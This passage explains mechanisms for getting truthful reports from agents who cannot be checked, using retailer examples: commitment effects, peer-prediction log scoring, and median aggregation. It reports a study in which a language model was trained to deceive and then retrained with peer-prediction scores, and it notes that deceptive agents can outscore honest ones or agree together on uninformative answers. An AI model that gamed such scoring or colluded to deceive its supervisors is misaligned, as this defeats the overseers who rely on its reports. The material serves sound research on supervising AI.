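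Scoring an agent's report against its own future behaviour creates a different problem, because the agent can make the report come true. A retailer that said it would order 15 more units might do so to earn the score, even if 6 would be better for its business. The report is then a commitment rather than a forecast, though a supplier may not mind, since a retailer that keeps its commitments is easy to plan for. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) identifies when an experimenter can pay people for honest answers about a decision without changing the decision. This is possible when people report their confidence in a multiple-choice answer that earns a fixed reward, but not in many other problems.

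### Comparing agents with each other

When nobody can check the truth, peer prediction scores an agent's answer by how much it helps to predict another agent's answer:

score = log P(other's answer, given this answer) − log P(other's answer)

A retailer's answer scores log 2, or 0.69, if it raises the probability of another retailer's answer from 30% to 60%, and −0.69 if it lowers that probability from 30% to 15%.

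In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it using peer-prediction scores. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the model that calculated the probabilities for the scores was about 60 times smaller. Evaluating two models on 37,000 questions took 20 to 80 hours of processor time, while having a model judge one model's answers took 10 to 30. In one set-up with four participants, deceptive agents scored higher than honest ones once they made up half of the group. Honest answers did better against deceptive ones when the scoring model was smaller.

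The method suits shared facts better than private sensitivities. According to *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), it needs a statistical link between what the agents privately know. Two retailers in the same town both have evidence about whether a spike in demand is temporary, so each one's answer helps to predict the other's. But how full one retailer's warehouse is may not help to predict the other's answer. Without a link, an agent scores at least as well by always giving the same answer as by answering honestly. Agents can also score well by all agreeing on an uninformative answer.

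Outlier-resistant rules such as the median need no payments or checks. They limit the damage a single liar can do, but two liars out of three can move the median almost anywhere. The median also doesn't help a wholesaler that needs the total of three retailers' orders. The wholesaler could cap each report at the largest increase that retailer has ever ordered, but the cap would also lower an honest report from a retailer that had just opened a second shop.
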